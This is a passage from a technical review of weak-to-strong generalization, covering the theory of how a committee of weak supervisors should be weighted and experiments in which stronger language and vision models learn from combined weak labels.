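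For the argument to work, the wrongly labelled questions need enough correctly labelled neighbours. Let B be the questions with a particular correct answer that the supervisor gets wrong, and A those with the same correct answer that it gets right. The condition, called *expansion*, is that every group U of questions in B, unless it is very small, satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{neighbours of }U\mid A)>c\cdot\Pr(U\mid B)$$

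for some constant c. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and c is 1. A group with a fifth of the wrong labels makes up 6% of all questions, and its neighbours include more than a fifth of the correctly labelled ones, or 14% of all questions. A student that always treats neighbours alike would have to contradict at least 14% of the labels, all correct, to match the 6% that are wrong. Lang and colleagues do not need the student to be this consistent. Their bounds require it to give most questions the same answer as most of their neighbours.

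Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students of very different accuracy. Suppose 100 questions are each paraphrased ten ways. One supervisor misjudges three paraphrases of every question, and another misjudges all ten paraphrases of 30 questions. Both are right 70% of the time. A student that gives all ten paraphrases of a question the same answer will get everything right if it learns from the first supervisor, but only 70% right if it learns from the second.

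Earlier theories of label models did not account for this. Lang and colleagues calculate that when labels are wrong 30% of the time, one such theory guarantees only that the student's error on the labelled questions is at most 84%. They also cite experiments in which most methods of combining rules did not significantly outperform a majority vote after the final model was trained. Better labels may make little difference if they remove only mistakes the student would have corrected anyway.

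### Which conditions later work adds

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests that the correctly labelled neighbours could be examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The weak supervisor labels them correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the same examples.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this process in a small neural network that learns new features during training. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is easy to recognize and its tail is hard. The weak model does no better than chance on pictures that show only the tail. If enough pictures show both, the stronger network can learn to recognize tails and reach almost zero error, even while its predictions still differ from some of its training labels. With plenty of data, this correction happens early in training.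 But in the paper's experiments, continuing until the network fitted every label brought its error back close to the weak model's.

The number of examples also affects whether a student outperforms its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can do so without the advantages many theories give it, such as more capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. In their linear model, student and supervisor have the same capacity and training rule, and both train to convergence. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it sees an intermediate number of the supervisor's labels. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's noise. For some levels of noise, the student does better in two separate ranges of label counts. Zeinalpour and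 Najafi also cite large experiments on language models in which adding more labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

### How errors from several supervisors combine

Li and Cai extend the projection picture to committees. Let f be the correct scores and let supervisor j's scores be

$$g_j=f+e_j$$

where eⱼ is that supervisor's error on each question. The errors may be biased or correlated in any way. The committee gives supervisor j a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1, so its combined score is f + Σwⱼeⱼ.

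Let P be the projection onto what the student can represent, and Q the part that the projection removes. A student trained on the combined scores learns Pf + ΣwⱼPeⱼ. Subtracting the truth, f = Pf + Qf, leaves

$$\text{student's mistakes}=\sum_j w_j\,Pe_j-Qf$$

The first term lies on the student's surface and the second is perpendicular to it, so their squares add without a cross term:

$$\text{student's error}=A+\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,\Gamma_{ij}=A+w^{\top}\Gamma w$$

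Here A is the average square of Qf, the error the student would have even with correct labels. Each entry in the table Γ is the average product of Peᵢ and Peⱼ for one pair of supervisors, i and j. Γ measures only *transmitted* errors, those the student can represent and therefore learns.

The committee's own error also includes the parts that the student drops. If Δ is the corresponding table for those parts, then

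$$\text{committee's error}=w^{\top}\Gamma w+w^{\top}\Delta w$$

The student improves on the committee's labels exactly when wᵀΔw is greater than A. With one supervisor and A = 0, the improvement equals the misfit.

A developer who wants accurate labels should minimize the committee's error, which depends on Γ + Δ, while one who wants an accurate student should minimize wᵀΓw. Even a developer who knows exactly how large each supervisor's errors are and how they are correlated knows only the sum Γ + Δ, not Γ itself. Li and Cai prove that, for any given weights, the student's error could still be anything from A to A plus the committee's error, provided that there are enough patterns the student can represent and enough it cannot. A measure such as the effective number of votes therefore describes the committee's labels but may be a poor guide to the student's error.

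### Weights that suit the committee but not the student

Consider two supervisors whose errors are u + v and 2v, and a student that can represent u and the truth but not v. The first supervisor has an error of 2 and the second an error of 4. Any positive weight on the second makes the committee's labels worse, so the most accurate committee gives it no weight. But the student does better when trained on the second supervisor, because it then learns no mistakes, whereas a student trained on the first learns the mistake u and has an error of 1.

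Conversely, a second supervisor can improve the labels without improving the student. If the supervisors' errors are u + v and u − v, giving them equal weight cancels v and cuts the committee's error from 2 to 1. The student would have dropped v anyway, so its error is 1 for every choice of weights.

There is no limit to how much worse the committee's best weights can be for the student, relative to the lowest error above A that any weights achieve. Suppose the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated and have these average squares:

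| | Part the student learns | Part the student drops | Best weight for the labels | Best weight for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 99% |
| Second supervisor | 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |

With the weights that make the labels most accurate, the student's error exceeds A by 0.98. The excess falls to 0.0099, about 99 times smaller, when the weights are chosen to minimize the student's error instead. It is so much smaller because the first supervisor makes very large mistakes that the student never learns.

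A developer could instead choose the weights that make the student improve most on its labels. Charikar and colleagues make a related suggestion, to look for supervisors with large misfits, and hope that combining several could give an improvement close to the sum of their misfits. In Li and Cai's model, no average with nonnegative weights can do this. The student never improves on the averaged labels by more than the largest improvement it could make on a single supervisor's labels, because averaging tends to cancel some of the errors before training.

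Improvement over the labels is also the wrong target because, as with PGR, a bad starting point can make a poor student look successful. Suppose one supervisor has a transmitted error of 10 and a dropped error of 11, while another has 0.01 and 1. The first gives the larger improvement, but its student ends up with an error 10 above A, compared with 0.01 above A for the second supervisor's student.

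### The same labels with two different truths

Li and Cai's main example returns to the three features u, z and v. The supervisors and the truth are

$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v,\qquad f=\tfrac12u+v$$

The student can use only u and z. Even with correct labels it would miss v, so A = 1.

The first supervisor's error is 1.5u + z, and the student learns all of it, so the student's error is 1 + 1.5² + 1² = 4.25. The second supervisor's error is −2.5u + z − 2v. The student learns only the −2.5u + z part, so its error is 1 + 2.5² + 1² = 8.25.

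The two supervisors err in opposite directions on u, so the right mixture cancels that mistake. With weights of 5/8 and 3/8, the remaining error on u is

$$\tfrac58\times1.5-\tfrac38\times2.5=0$$

Both supervisors make the same mistake on z, so no choice of weights removes it. The student's total error is 2 (1 from the missing v and 1 from z), less than half the 4.25 it would get from the better supervisor alone.

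Now suppose every sign in the truth is reversed, making it −u/2 − v, while both supervisors give the same scores. The second supervisor becomes the better one, and the best weights become 3/8 and 5/8. The table gives the errors in both cases.

| Weights on the two supervisors | Labels, original truth | Student, original truth | Labels, reversed truth | Student, reversed truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
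| First only | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 1.45 | 2.09 | 4.65 | 3.69 |
| 5/8 and 3/8 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Equal | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 and 5/8 | 3.56 | 3.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Second only | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

In the original case, weights of 70% and 30% give the most accurate labels, but weights of 62.5% and 37.5% give the most accurate student. With the student's best weights, the committee meets the second standard because its student beats the best member's student. It fails the first because the student's error of 2 is higher than its labels' error of 1.56. It also fails the third because a student trained on correct labels would have an error of 1.

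Without correct labels, the company cannot tell which of the two truths holds. In both cases the supervisors give the same scores, so they disagree on the same questions, and a student trained on any mixture of those scores is the same. Disagreement between two supervisors shows only the difference between their errors, which stays the same if the truth shifts and both errors shift to compensate. The company therefore cannot measure the error they share, and the best weights depend on it.

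Li and Cai calculate how much error this ignorance must add. If the first supervisor has weight t, the student's coefficient on u is 4t − 2, but it should be ½ or −½. The excess error over the best mixture is therefore (4t − 2 − ½)² under one truth and (4t − 2 + ½)² under the other. The average of the two is (4t − 2)² + ¼, so no method without correct labels can guarantee an expected excess below ¼ under both truths. Equal weights (t = ½) give an excess of exactly ¼ under each.

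A combination can thus beat its best member by a wide margin even when the supervisors' agreement can't identify the best combination. In this example, the company would benefit from equal weights, which give an error of 2.25 under either truth, compared with 4.25 for the better supervisor alone. But equal weights can also do worse than the better supervisor. For the two supervisors with transmitted errors of 0.01 and 1, equal weights would leave the student with an excess error of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 from the better supervisor alone.

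#### What extra assumptions could reveal

Knowing that the student can represent the truth would not be enough to determine the best weights. If the truth were either u/2 or −u/2, the company could calculate the student's improvement over its labels from the misfit in both cases. But the best weights would be 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other, so the company would have to know which case it was in to choose them.

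With at least three supervisors, an assumption like those behind label models can reduce the missing information to a single number. The assumption is that each supervisor's error is uncorrelated with the scores of students trained on the other supervisors. It is not enough for the supervisors' errors to be uncorrelated with each other, because removing what the student cannot represent can introduce a correlation. The company cannot check the assumption from unlabelled data.

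Knowing exactly how each supervisor's scores depend on the truth would also help, because the scores would then reveal part of the truth directly. We could know this if, for example, each supervisor were a linear model with known features and a known training rule. Such knowledge is unrealistic for human reviewers or language models, and Li and Cai show that even exact knowledge of the training can leave the best weights undetermined.

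### How many correct labels settle the weights

In the example, the company needs to learn only one number, the coefficient of u in the truth. Given n questions with correct scores, it can estimate this number by multiplying each score by that question's u and averaging the results. With the original truth, uf = ½ + uv, and uv averages zero, so the estimate is right on average. If the estimate is c, the first supervisor's weight should be (2 + c)/4, so an estimate of ½ gives a weight of 5/8.

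The variance of uv is 1, so the expected excess error from using the estimated weights is at most 1/n. If the correct scores contain random noise with variance σ², the bound becomes (1 + σ²)/n. With noise-free labels, the bound is 0.25 for four labels, which equals the excess error from equal weights, and 0.01 for 100 labels.

For m supervisors, Li and Cai prove a bound of

$$\text{expected excess error}\le\frac{v_0^2\,d}{n},\qquad d\le m-1$$

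where d is the number of independent ways in which the supervisors' students differ. The quantity v₀² limits the average squared difference between a correct label and some reference prediction chosen in advance, so a good reference reduces the cost. Adding a copy of an existing supervisor does not increase d. With ten supervisors and v₀² = 1, 900 labels are enough for an expected excess of 0.01. The bound does not depend on the size of the student, and no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

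These labels determine the weights but may not show whether the student is better than the committee's labels. In the example, that depends on the coefficient of v, which the student cannot represent. The company would have to estimate that coefficient separately.

#### When to train on the correct labels instead

The company could also train the student directly on its correct labels. In Li and Cai's small example it should do so, because the student has only two coefficients to learn. Estimating both by the same kind of average gives an expected error of 1 + 2.25/n. With ten noise-free labels that is about 1.23, compared with up to 2.1 for a student trained on the weighted committee. The committee's error can never fall below 2, because both supervisors make the same mistake on z.

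A committee is more useful when the student has much more to learn. Suppose the student has 1,000 adjustable coefficients, the truth has an average square of 1, and the noise in the correct labels has a variance of 0.5. Five supervisors can be combined so that their student has an error of only 0.1. Li and Cai's formula, which assumes that all the functions are linear in normally distributed features, gives an expected error of

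$$0.1+\frac{(0.5+0.1)\times4}{100-4-1}\approx0.125$$

when the company uses 100 correct labels to set the weights. If the truth is equally likely to point in any direction, no method that uses only those 100 labels can have an average error below 0.9.

With enough correct labels, direct training overtakes the committee's student, because it keeps improving while the student cannot go below 0.1. Under the same assumptions, ordinary least squares on the correct labels alone catches up at about 6,000 labels. Direct training may catch up sooner on real tasks, because the truth often depends mostly on a few strong features, which makes it easier to learn. Li and Cai conclude that weak supervisors are worth using when correct labels are scarce relative to what the student must learn and some combination of the supervisors already captures most of the truth. They also note that a developer cannot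 observe how much of the truth the best combination captures. Their comparison doesn't cover methods that set the weights with the correct labels and then use the same labels to correct the student's remaining mistakes.

A random sample of labels can also miss some kinds of question entirely. If one kind makes up 1% of the data, a sample of 100 labels will miss it about 37% of the time. If the best weights depend on those questions, a company whose sample missed them has no evidence about them. Li and Cai construct cases in which the supervisors' errors have exactly the same sizes and correlations, but the number of labels needed differs enormously because some kinds of question are rare.

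### Where the model stops applying

The exact formula applies to squared error on numerical scores. A student can train on an average of several yes-or-no votes, but the formula does not describe a student trained on their majority vote, because that is not a weighted average. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's extension to cross-entropy covers only one supervisor, and Li and Cai leave committees with other losses as an open problem.

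The student must also be a linear learner, which means that training it on a mixture of the supervisors' labels gives the same mixture of the outputs it would produce if trained on each supervisor alone. A student that trains only its last layer with squared error meets this condition, provided the developer keeps the same settings for every mixture. Even then, the simple form A + wᵀΓw holds only if the student fits its labels as closely as it can. Regularization, which pulls the student's answers towards zero, adds a term that can make inaccurate labels better than correct ones. For example, suppose the correct score is always 1 and a heavily regularized student learns half of any score it is trained on. It would answer 0.5 after training on correct labels, but would correctly answer 1 after training on a supervisor who always says 2.

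All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The experiments leave open whether the correlation is this weak among real supervisors.

The model doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which changes the student's features as well as how it combines them. In that case, a developer can't use two students trained on separate supervisors to predict what a student trained on a mixture would do, and would need a new training run for each set of weights on the supervisors. The best weights could also depend on when training stops, since the student in Oh and colleagues' experiments first corrected its supervisor's mistakes and later learned them.

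## Experiments that train a stronger model on several weak ones

As the theory predicts, a more accurate committee does not always produce a more accurate student. Several experiments have measured the accuracy of both, and the two accuracies often changed by different amounts.

### Resampled and boosted GPT-2 models

In February 2024, Sang and colleagues used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to test two standard ways of building a committee. They paired each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the models had to label each pair correct or incorrect. The supervisors were small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the students were larger versions.

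The first method was *bagging*, which trains each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with repeats, so that members make somewhat different mistakes. The table also includes a committee of 13 classifiers that take activations from different layers of the same GPT-2 medium as input.

| Supervision | Supervisors' accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
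| One GPT-2 small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 bagged GPT-2 small | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 bagged GPT-2 medium | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of GPT-2 medium | 71.9% | – | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Bagging 17 small models raised their accuracy by 2.8 points and helped the two smaller students, but the XL student stayed at 68.2%. The committee's labels therefore did better than its largest student on the second standard, which requires the committee to beat its best single member. The committee failed the first standard because none of its students was more accurate than the committee. Sang and colleagues give no ceiling for these students, so the third standard is untested.

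They suggest that the gap between supervisor and student was too wide for the better labels to help. But a single small supervisor helped the XL student more than it helped the medium student, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Another possibility is that bagging mostly removed erratic mistakes that the XL student had already learned to ignore.

The 13-layer committee was more accurate than the seven bagged models, but its students were less accurate than the bagged models' students. This could happen if the student learned more of the layer committee's errors, as Li and Cai's theory allows. But the differences are at most 0.7 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of about one point because the test had only 2,000 question-answer pairs.

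AdaBoost did worse than bagging. Three boosted members raised the supervisors' accuracy from 68.5% to 68.6%, while the XL student's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.6%. The members scored 68.5%, 63.8% and 52%. Training barely reduced the third member's loss on the reweighted examples, so it had almost none of the advantage over chance that boosting needs. Vote weights calculated from the three members' accuracies would be 0.39, 0.28 and 0.04, so the first member would outvote the other two together. AdaBoost calculates its weights from errors on the reweighted examples instead, but similar weights would explain why the committee was barely more accurate than its first member.

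A related method, gradient boosting, raised the supervisors' accuracy to 69.5% but lowered the XL student's to 67.9%. Even bagging's gain is uncertain, because the single GPT-2 small scored 66.1% in the bagging experiment and 68.5% in the boosting one. That 2.4-point difference is nearly as large as bagging's gain.

#### Help from the stronger model

Sang and colleagues also let a stronger model assist the supervisor. The supervisor was Qwen-1.8B-chat, and both the assistant and the student started from Qwen-7B. In one version, the assistant wrote background information about each question before the supervisor judged the answer. In another, two copies of the assistant argued for and against the answer over three rounds.

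| Supervision | Supervisor's accuracy | Student |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| With background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Vote of 11 runs with background information | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| After three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background information raised the student's accuracy by 2.2 points, and voting over 11 runs added only another 0.3. The runs came from the same supervisor and differed only in their random sampling, so they probably shared many errors.

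Debate slightly reduced accuracy. Sang and colleagues think the long arguments confused the small judge. For example, the judge rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to what organic chemistry studies when asked directly, but accepted it after reading the arguments. This experiment used one judge, and adding more would help only if the same arguments did not mislead most of them.

### Boosting one token at a time

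Agrawal and colleagues had more success with EnsemW2S, their version of boosting that reweights individual tokens. Each new member's vote weight depends on its weighted error εₜ and on the error ε_pre that the pretrained model made before any fine-tuning:

$$\alpha_t=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}+\log\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

The first term is the ordinary log-odds weight, which is negative for a member that gets most tokens wrong. But a model that picks the right token 30% of the time from a vocabulary of thousands is still useful. The second term makes the total weight positive exactly when εₜ is below ε_pre. If the pretrained model is wrong on 80% of tokens and the new member on 70%, the total weight is −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54.

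The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each token that the member got wrong by e^α, which is 1.71 here, and rescales all the weights. This raises the wrong tokens' share of the total weight from 70% to 80%, so under the new weights the member is only as accurate as the pretrained model was at the start. The same step in AdaBoost makes the latest classifier no better than a coin flip on the reweighted examples.

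An older multiclass version of AdaBoost uses log(c − 1) as the second term in the formula for each member's weight, where c is the number of possible labels. With 4,000 possible tokens, this term is 8.3. Members with errors of 30% and 60% would then have weights of 9.1 and 7.9, so the better one would count only slightly more. With Agrawal and colleagues' formula and a pretrained error of 80%, the weights are 2.2 and 1.0.

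#### Gains for the committee and the student

The main experiments used up to five Qwen2.5-3B supervisors and a Qwen2.5-7B student. Unlike Burns and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues also trained the student on the correctly labelled questions they had used to train the supervisors. The baseline is the first supervisor, which is probably the best one, since training for later supervisors concentrates on the tokens that earlier ones got wrong.

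| Questions | One supervisor | Committee | Student of one | Student of committee | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC), random split | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Cause and effect (Quartz), random split | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Mathematics, random split | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Science (ARC), easy to hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
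| Cause and effect (Quartz), easy to hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

The committee scored 1 to 4 points higher than its first member, and its student scored 1.3 to about 3 points higher than the first member's student. These results meet the first and second standards in every row. The committee's student came within a point of the ceiling on the random splits but was 4.5 points short of it on hard science questions.

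In four of the five rows, the committee of 3B models was more accurate than both the 7B student that had learned from one supervisor and a 7B model trained directly on the correctly labelled questions. A developer who wanted only the most accurate answers could therefore have used the committee instead of the student.

The figures for hard mathematics questions are less reliable. The main results list 33.0% for one supervisor and 37.0% for the committee, but the same two numbers appear for college mathematics, and another comparison lists 50.2% for the single supervisor. The lower figures are probably a copying error.

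Agrawal and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of models from the Pythia family on Quartz, each with a committee of two to five supervisors. On the random split, five of the pairs failed the first standard because the committee was more accurate than its student. But all 15 students did better than students of a single supervisor.

This happened even though the committee's labels were hardly more accurate. In the six pairs whose supervisors had at least 410 million parameters, the committee chose the right option for the student's training questions only 0.1 points more often on average, but the students gained 1.8 points. When the models moved from easy questions to hard ones, the committee's labels were less accurate in all six pairs, by 1.2 points on average, but five of the six students still improved. The committee's mistakes may have been harder for the student to learn. The committee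 also predicted more individual tokens correctly, which could have helped the student even when the committee chose the wrong option.

Combining more models was not enough by itself to improve results, since five Qwen2.5-3B members with equal weights scored 52.8% on ARC and 76.0% on Quartz, less than a single supervisor. Comparing this committee with the boosted one doesn't isolate the effect of the vote weights, because the boosted committee's size was chosen using a validation set, while the equal-weight committee always had five members. In the Pythia experiments, the reported weights were nearly equal, about 10.8 with one member and 10.7 with three.

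On SciQ with GPT-2 supervisors, Agrawal and colleagues found that AdaBoost raised accuracy by an average of 6.5% on random splits and 3% on easy-to-hard splits. Sang and colleagues saw almost no gain from AdaBoost with similar models and the same dataset, and neither paper explains the difference. *LLMBoost* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 3.9% over other ways of combining language models. Each model takes the previous model's internal states as input and is trained to correct that model's wrong tokens. The method needs correct labels throughout and trains no stronger student, so it does not test the three standards.

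#### Whether the theorem covers this method

Agrawal and colleagues prove that training error falls exponentially as long as every member's weighted error is below ε_pre. They define each token's margin as the vote weight on the correct token minus 1/r times the total vote weight on wrong tokens, where r = ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre). They assume that the margin is zero or negative whenever the committee picks the wrong token.

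That assumption fails when ε_pre is above one half. If the pretrained model is wrong on 80% of tokens, r is 4, so votes for wrong tokens count only a quarter as much in the margin as votes for the right one. A committee that gives the right token a weight of 2 and one wrong token a weight of 3 picks the wrong one, but the margin is still positive, at 2 − 3/4 = 1.25.

The theorem's conclusion can be false. Suppose the correct token is A in half of the training examples and B in the other half. The first member always answers A, so its error is 50%, below the pretrained model's 80%, and its vote weight is 1.39. After reweighting, the B examples carry 80% of the weight. The second member always answers B, so its weighted error is 20% and its vote weight is 2.77. The committee now always answers B. If later members continue to alternate, each has a weighted error of 20%, and the theorem's bound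 falls below 0.1% after ten rounds. But the committee gives the same answer to every example, so it is always wrong on half of them.

If ε_pre is at most one half, the proof's assumption holds, but the condition is at least as strict as AdaBoost's. The theorem therefore fails in exactly the cases for which Agrawal and colleagues relaxed the condition. Such cases occur in their experiments, where a single Pythia-70M predicted only about 18% of tokens correctly on Quartz, even after fine-tuning.

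The bound on training error doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because it only counts mistakes on a fixed set of examples. Independence matters for the claim that the committee will also do well on new text, and tokens aren't independent, because each one depends on those before it. Agrawal and colleagues offer a second argument that allows for dependent tokens and adds only a small error term. But this argument treats the committee as if it had been chosen without using the training text, so the same guarantee would apply to a committee that had merely memorized that text.

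Both arguments also assume that the preceding tokens are correct. When the committee writes a label itself, an early mistake can affect everything after it. Even if each of ten tokens has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time. The experimental gains are better evidence for EnsemW2S than the theorem is.

### Specialists for different questions

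Voting gives little weight to an expert when most of the committee disagrees. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, instead assign each question to one specialist. They tested this on ImageNet, a dataset of pictures in 1,000 classes, with supervisors built on AlexNet and a student built on the much stronger DINOv2.

1. A generalist supervisor labels all the pictures, and the student trains on its labels.
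2. Two specialists, each responsible for 500 classes, label the pictures. For each picture, the method chooses the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. The method discards labels that differ too much from the predictions of the students, and the student trains on the rest.
4. The process repeats with four specialists and then with eight, who each cover 125 classes.

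When every picture was assigned to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than five points. Part of this gain comes from the assignment itself, because it reveals which eighth of the classes contains the correct answer. Liu and Alahi's method has to infer the assignment from the student, and it achieved about two thirds of the gain.

The student can also choose the wrong specialist. If it mistakes a husky for a wolf and the two classes belong to different specialists, the method may send the picture to the wolf specialist, which was not trained on huskies. The filter may then keep the wrong label because the specialist and the student agree.

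Liu and Alahi report that PGR improved by more than 15% on ImageNet with eight specialists. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of image, six specialists improved it by 17% when each label named a single class and 14% when it gave probabilities. They compare against a student of the generalist, which is a reasonable test of the second standard. The generalist is the natural choice for the best single supervisor because no specialist covers the whole task. But some of the gain could come from filtering and from training the student several times.

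### Five supervisors from different model families

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of the second standard, because it includes a separate student trained on each supervisor's labels. The supervisors, GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama, had accuracies between 68.5% and 73.1% on SciQ. The student, Qwen-7B, had a ceiling of 89.8%.

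They compared three ways of combining the labels. The simplest averages the student's loss over the supervisors, which is equivalent to training on the average label. The second is the label model of Fu and colleagues.

In the third, Bayesian method, the student gives two positive numbers, one for yes and one for no. Values of 3 and 1 mean a 75% chance of yes, as do 30 and 10, but the larger values express more certainty. If a is the number for the label that a supervisor chose and s is the sum of both numbers, the loss is

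$$\log s-\log a=-\log\frac{a}{s}$$

This is the ordinary loss for a predicted probability of a/s, so this part of the method treats the supervisors' labels exactly as averaging does. The method differs from averaging because it adds a penalty that makes the student less certain when its prediction conflicts with a label.

Cui and colleagues also tested each method with the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, which lets the student train partly on its own answers.

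| Supervision | Student without confidence term | Student with confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member of the three | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Three supervisors, averaged | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three supervisors, label model | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| Best single member of the five | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, label model | 83.2% | 85.5% |
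| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Without the confidence term, five supervisors were no better than the best one. With it, the student trained by the Bayesian committee beat the best member's student by 2.3 points, and the student trained by averaging beat it by 1.0. The method mattered more for the committee of three, where averaging did a point worse than the best member and the Bayesian method did 0.9 points better. These are averages over three runs, and accuracy typically varied between runs by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

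The supervisors' accuracy was a poor predictor of how well their students did. OPT-1.3B was less accurate than TinyLlama (69.9% against 73.1%), but its student did slightly better than TinyLlama's when trained with the confidence term.

Cui and colleagues report that pairs of supervisors agreed about 75% of the time and take this as a sign that their mistakes complement each other. But supervisors with these accuracies would agree only 59% of the time if their errors were independent. The higher agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.39, which makes the five supervisors equivalent to roughly two independent ones. Kohli found something close to this with much newer judges. The correlation also helps explain why simply averaging the labels added so little.

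In a second task, the models extracted details such as names and places from spoken commands, and Cui and colleagues scored them with a measure that gives partial credit. The best single supervisor's student scored 70.2 and the Bayesian committee's student scored 72.1, against a ceiling of 74.8. Another method had the supervisors jointly choose one answer for the student to learn. Without the confidence term, its student's score fell from 70.3 to 67.1 when the committee grew from three members to five. Cui and colleagues suspect that one weak member's answers, those of TinyLlama, made the joint choice worse.

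### Learning the weights together with the student

Supervisors may differ more on unfamiliar data, which makes it more important to know which ones to trust. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another. With a single supervisor and artificially corrupted pictures, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

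Their method, RAVEN, first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then alternates between updating the student and updating the weight given to each supervisor, both to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted labels. They report improvements over the best competing method of 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on preference tasks. For image classification, the competing methods included equal weights, Cui and colleagues' Bayesian method and a version of Liu and Alahi's.

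RAVEN may work more by selecting a supervisor than by combining several. For a fixed student, RAVEN's loss is a weighted average of the student's losses on each supervisor's labels. If the weights cannot be negative, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the supervisor whose labels best match the student's predictions. Gradual updates can keep some weight on the others, but Jeon and colleagues found that the most accurate supervisor usually received the highest weight. Selecting the best supervisor would be useful to a company that cannot tell which one it is, but it is a weaker achievement than beating that supervisor.

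The method also relies on the student being right where the supervisors disagree. If most of the supervisors share a mistake and the student learns it in the initial training, the method will give those supervisors more weight.

### Making better use of one supervisor

A developer could also keep one supervisor and discard its least reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses a supervisor's internal activations to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The network learns from a dataset with known answers and then scores the supervisor's labels on other datasets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

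They compared this filter with one that keeps the labels that two supervisors agree on. The table gives each method's average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. All methods used the same number of training examples. OLMo2-1B supervised the OLMo2 students and Qwen3-0.6B supervised the Qwen3 students.

| Student | Random labels from one supervisor | Labels on which two agree | Trust filter on one supervisor | Correct labels |
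|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The agreement filter helped the OLMo2 students but reduced the accuracy of these three Qwen3 students. The trust filter did better than the agreement filter for all eight students that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested, and students trained with it usually did almost as well as those trained on correct labels. A simpler filter also beat the agreement filter every time. It kept the labels in which a single supervisor, given five worked examples, was most confident.

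Keeping only the labels that supervisors agree on improves accuracy less when the supervisors share errors. If two supervisors are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, 84% of the labels they agree on are correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, only 77% are correct.

The trust filter still has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses correct labels from another dataset and the agreement filter uses none. A committee could use the same labels to set its weights, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test this. They found that the trust filter transferred well between datasets of the same kind but poorly between different tasks, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

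Their results also show why a student can appear to exceed the third standard. On chess puzzles, a Qwen3-14B student trained on filtered labels scored 44.1%, compared with 39.9% for one trained on the correct moves for other puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

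### Comparing the gains

The table compares each method with a single supervisor, in percentage points of accuracy. It leaves out the papers by Liu and Alahi and by Jeon and colleagues, whose main results are not in that unit.

| Method | Change in supervisors' accuracy | Change in student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues: 17 bagged models, XL student | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| Sang and colleagues: AdaBoost, XL student | +0.1 | −0.9 |
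| Agrawal and colleagues: EnsemW2S, random splits | +2.3 to +4.0 | +2.0 to +3.2 |
| Cui and colleagues: five supervisors on SciQ, averaged | – | 0.0 to +1.0 |
| Cui and colleagues: five supervisors on SciQ, Bayesian | – | −0.1 to +2.3 |
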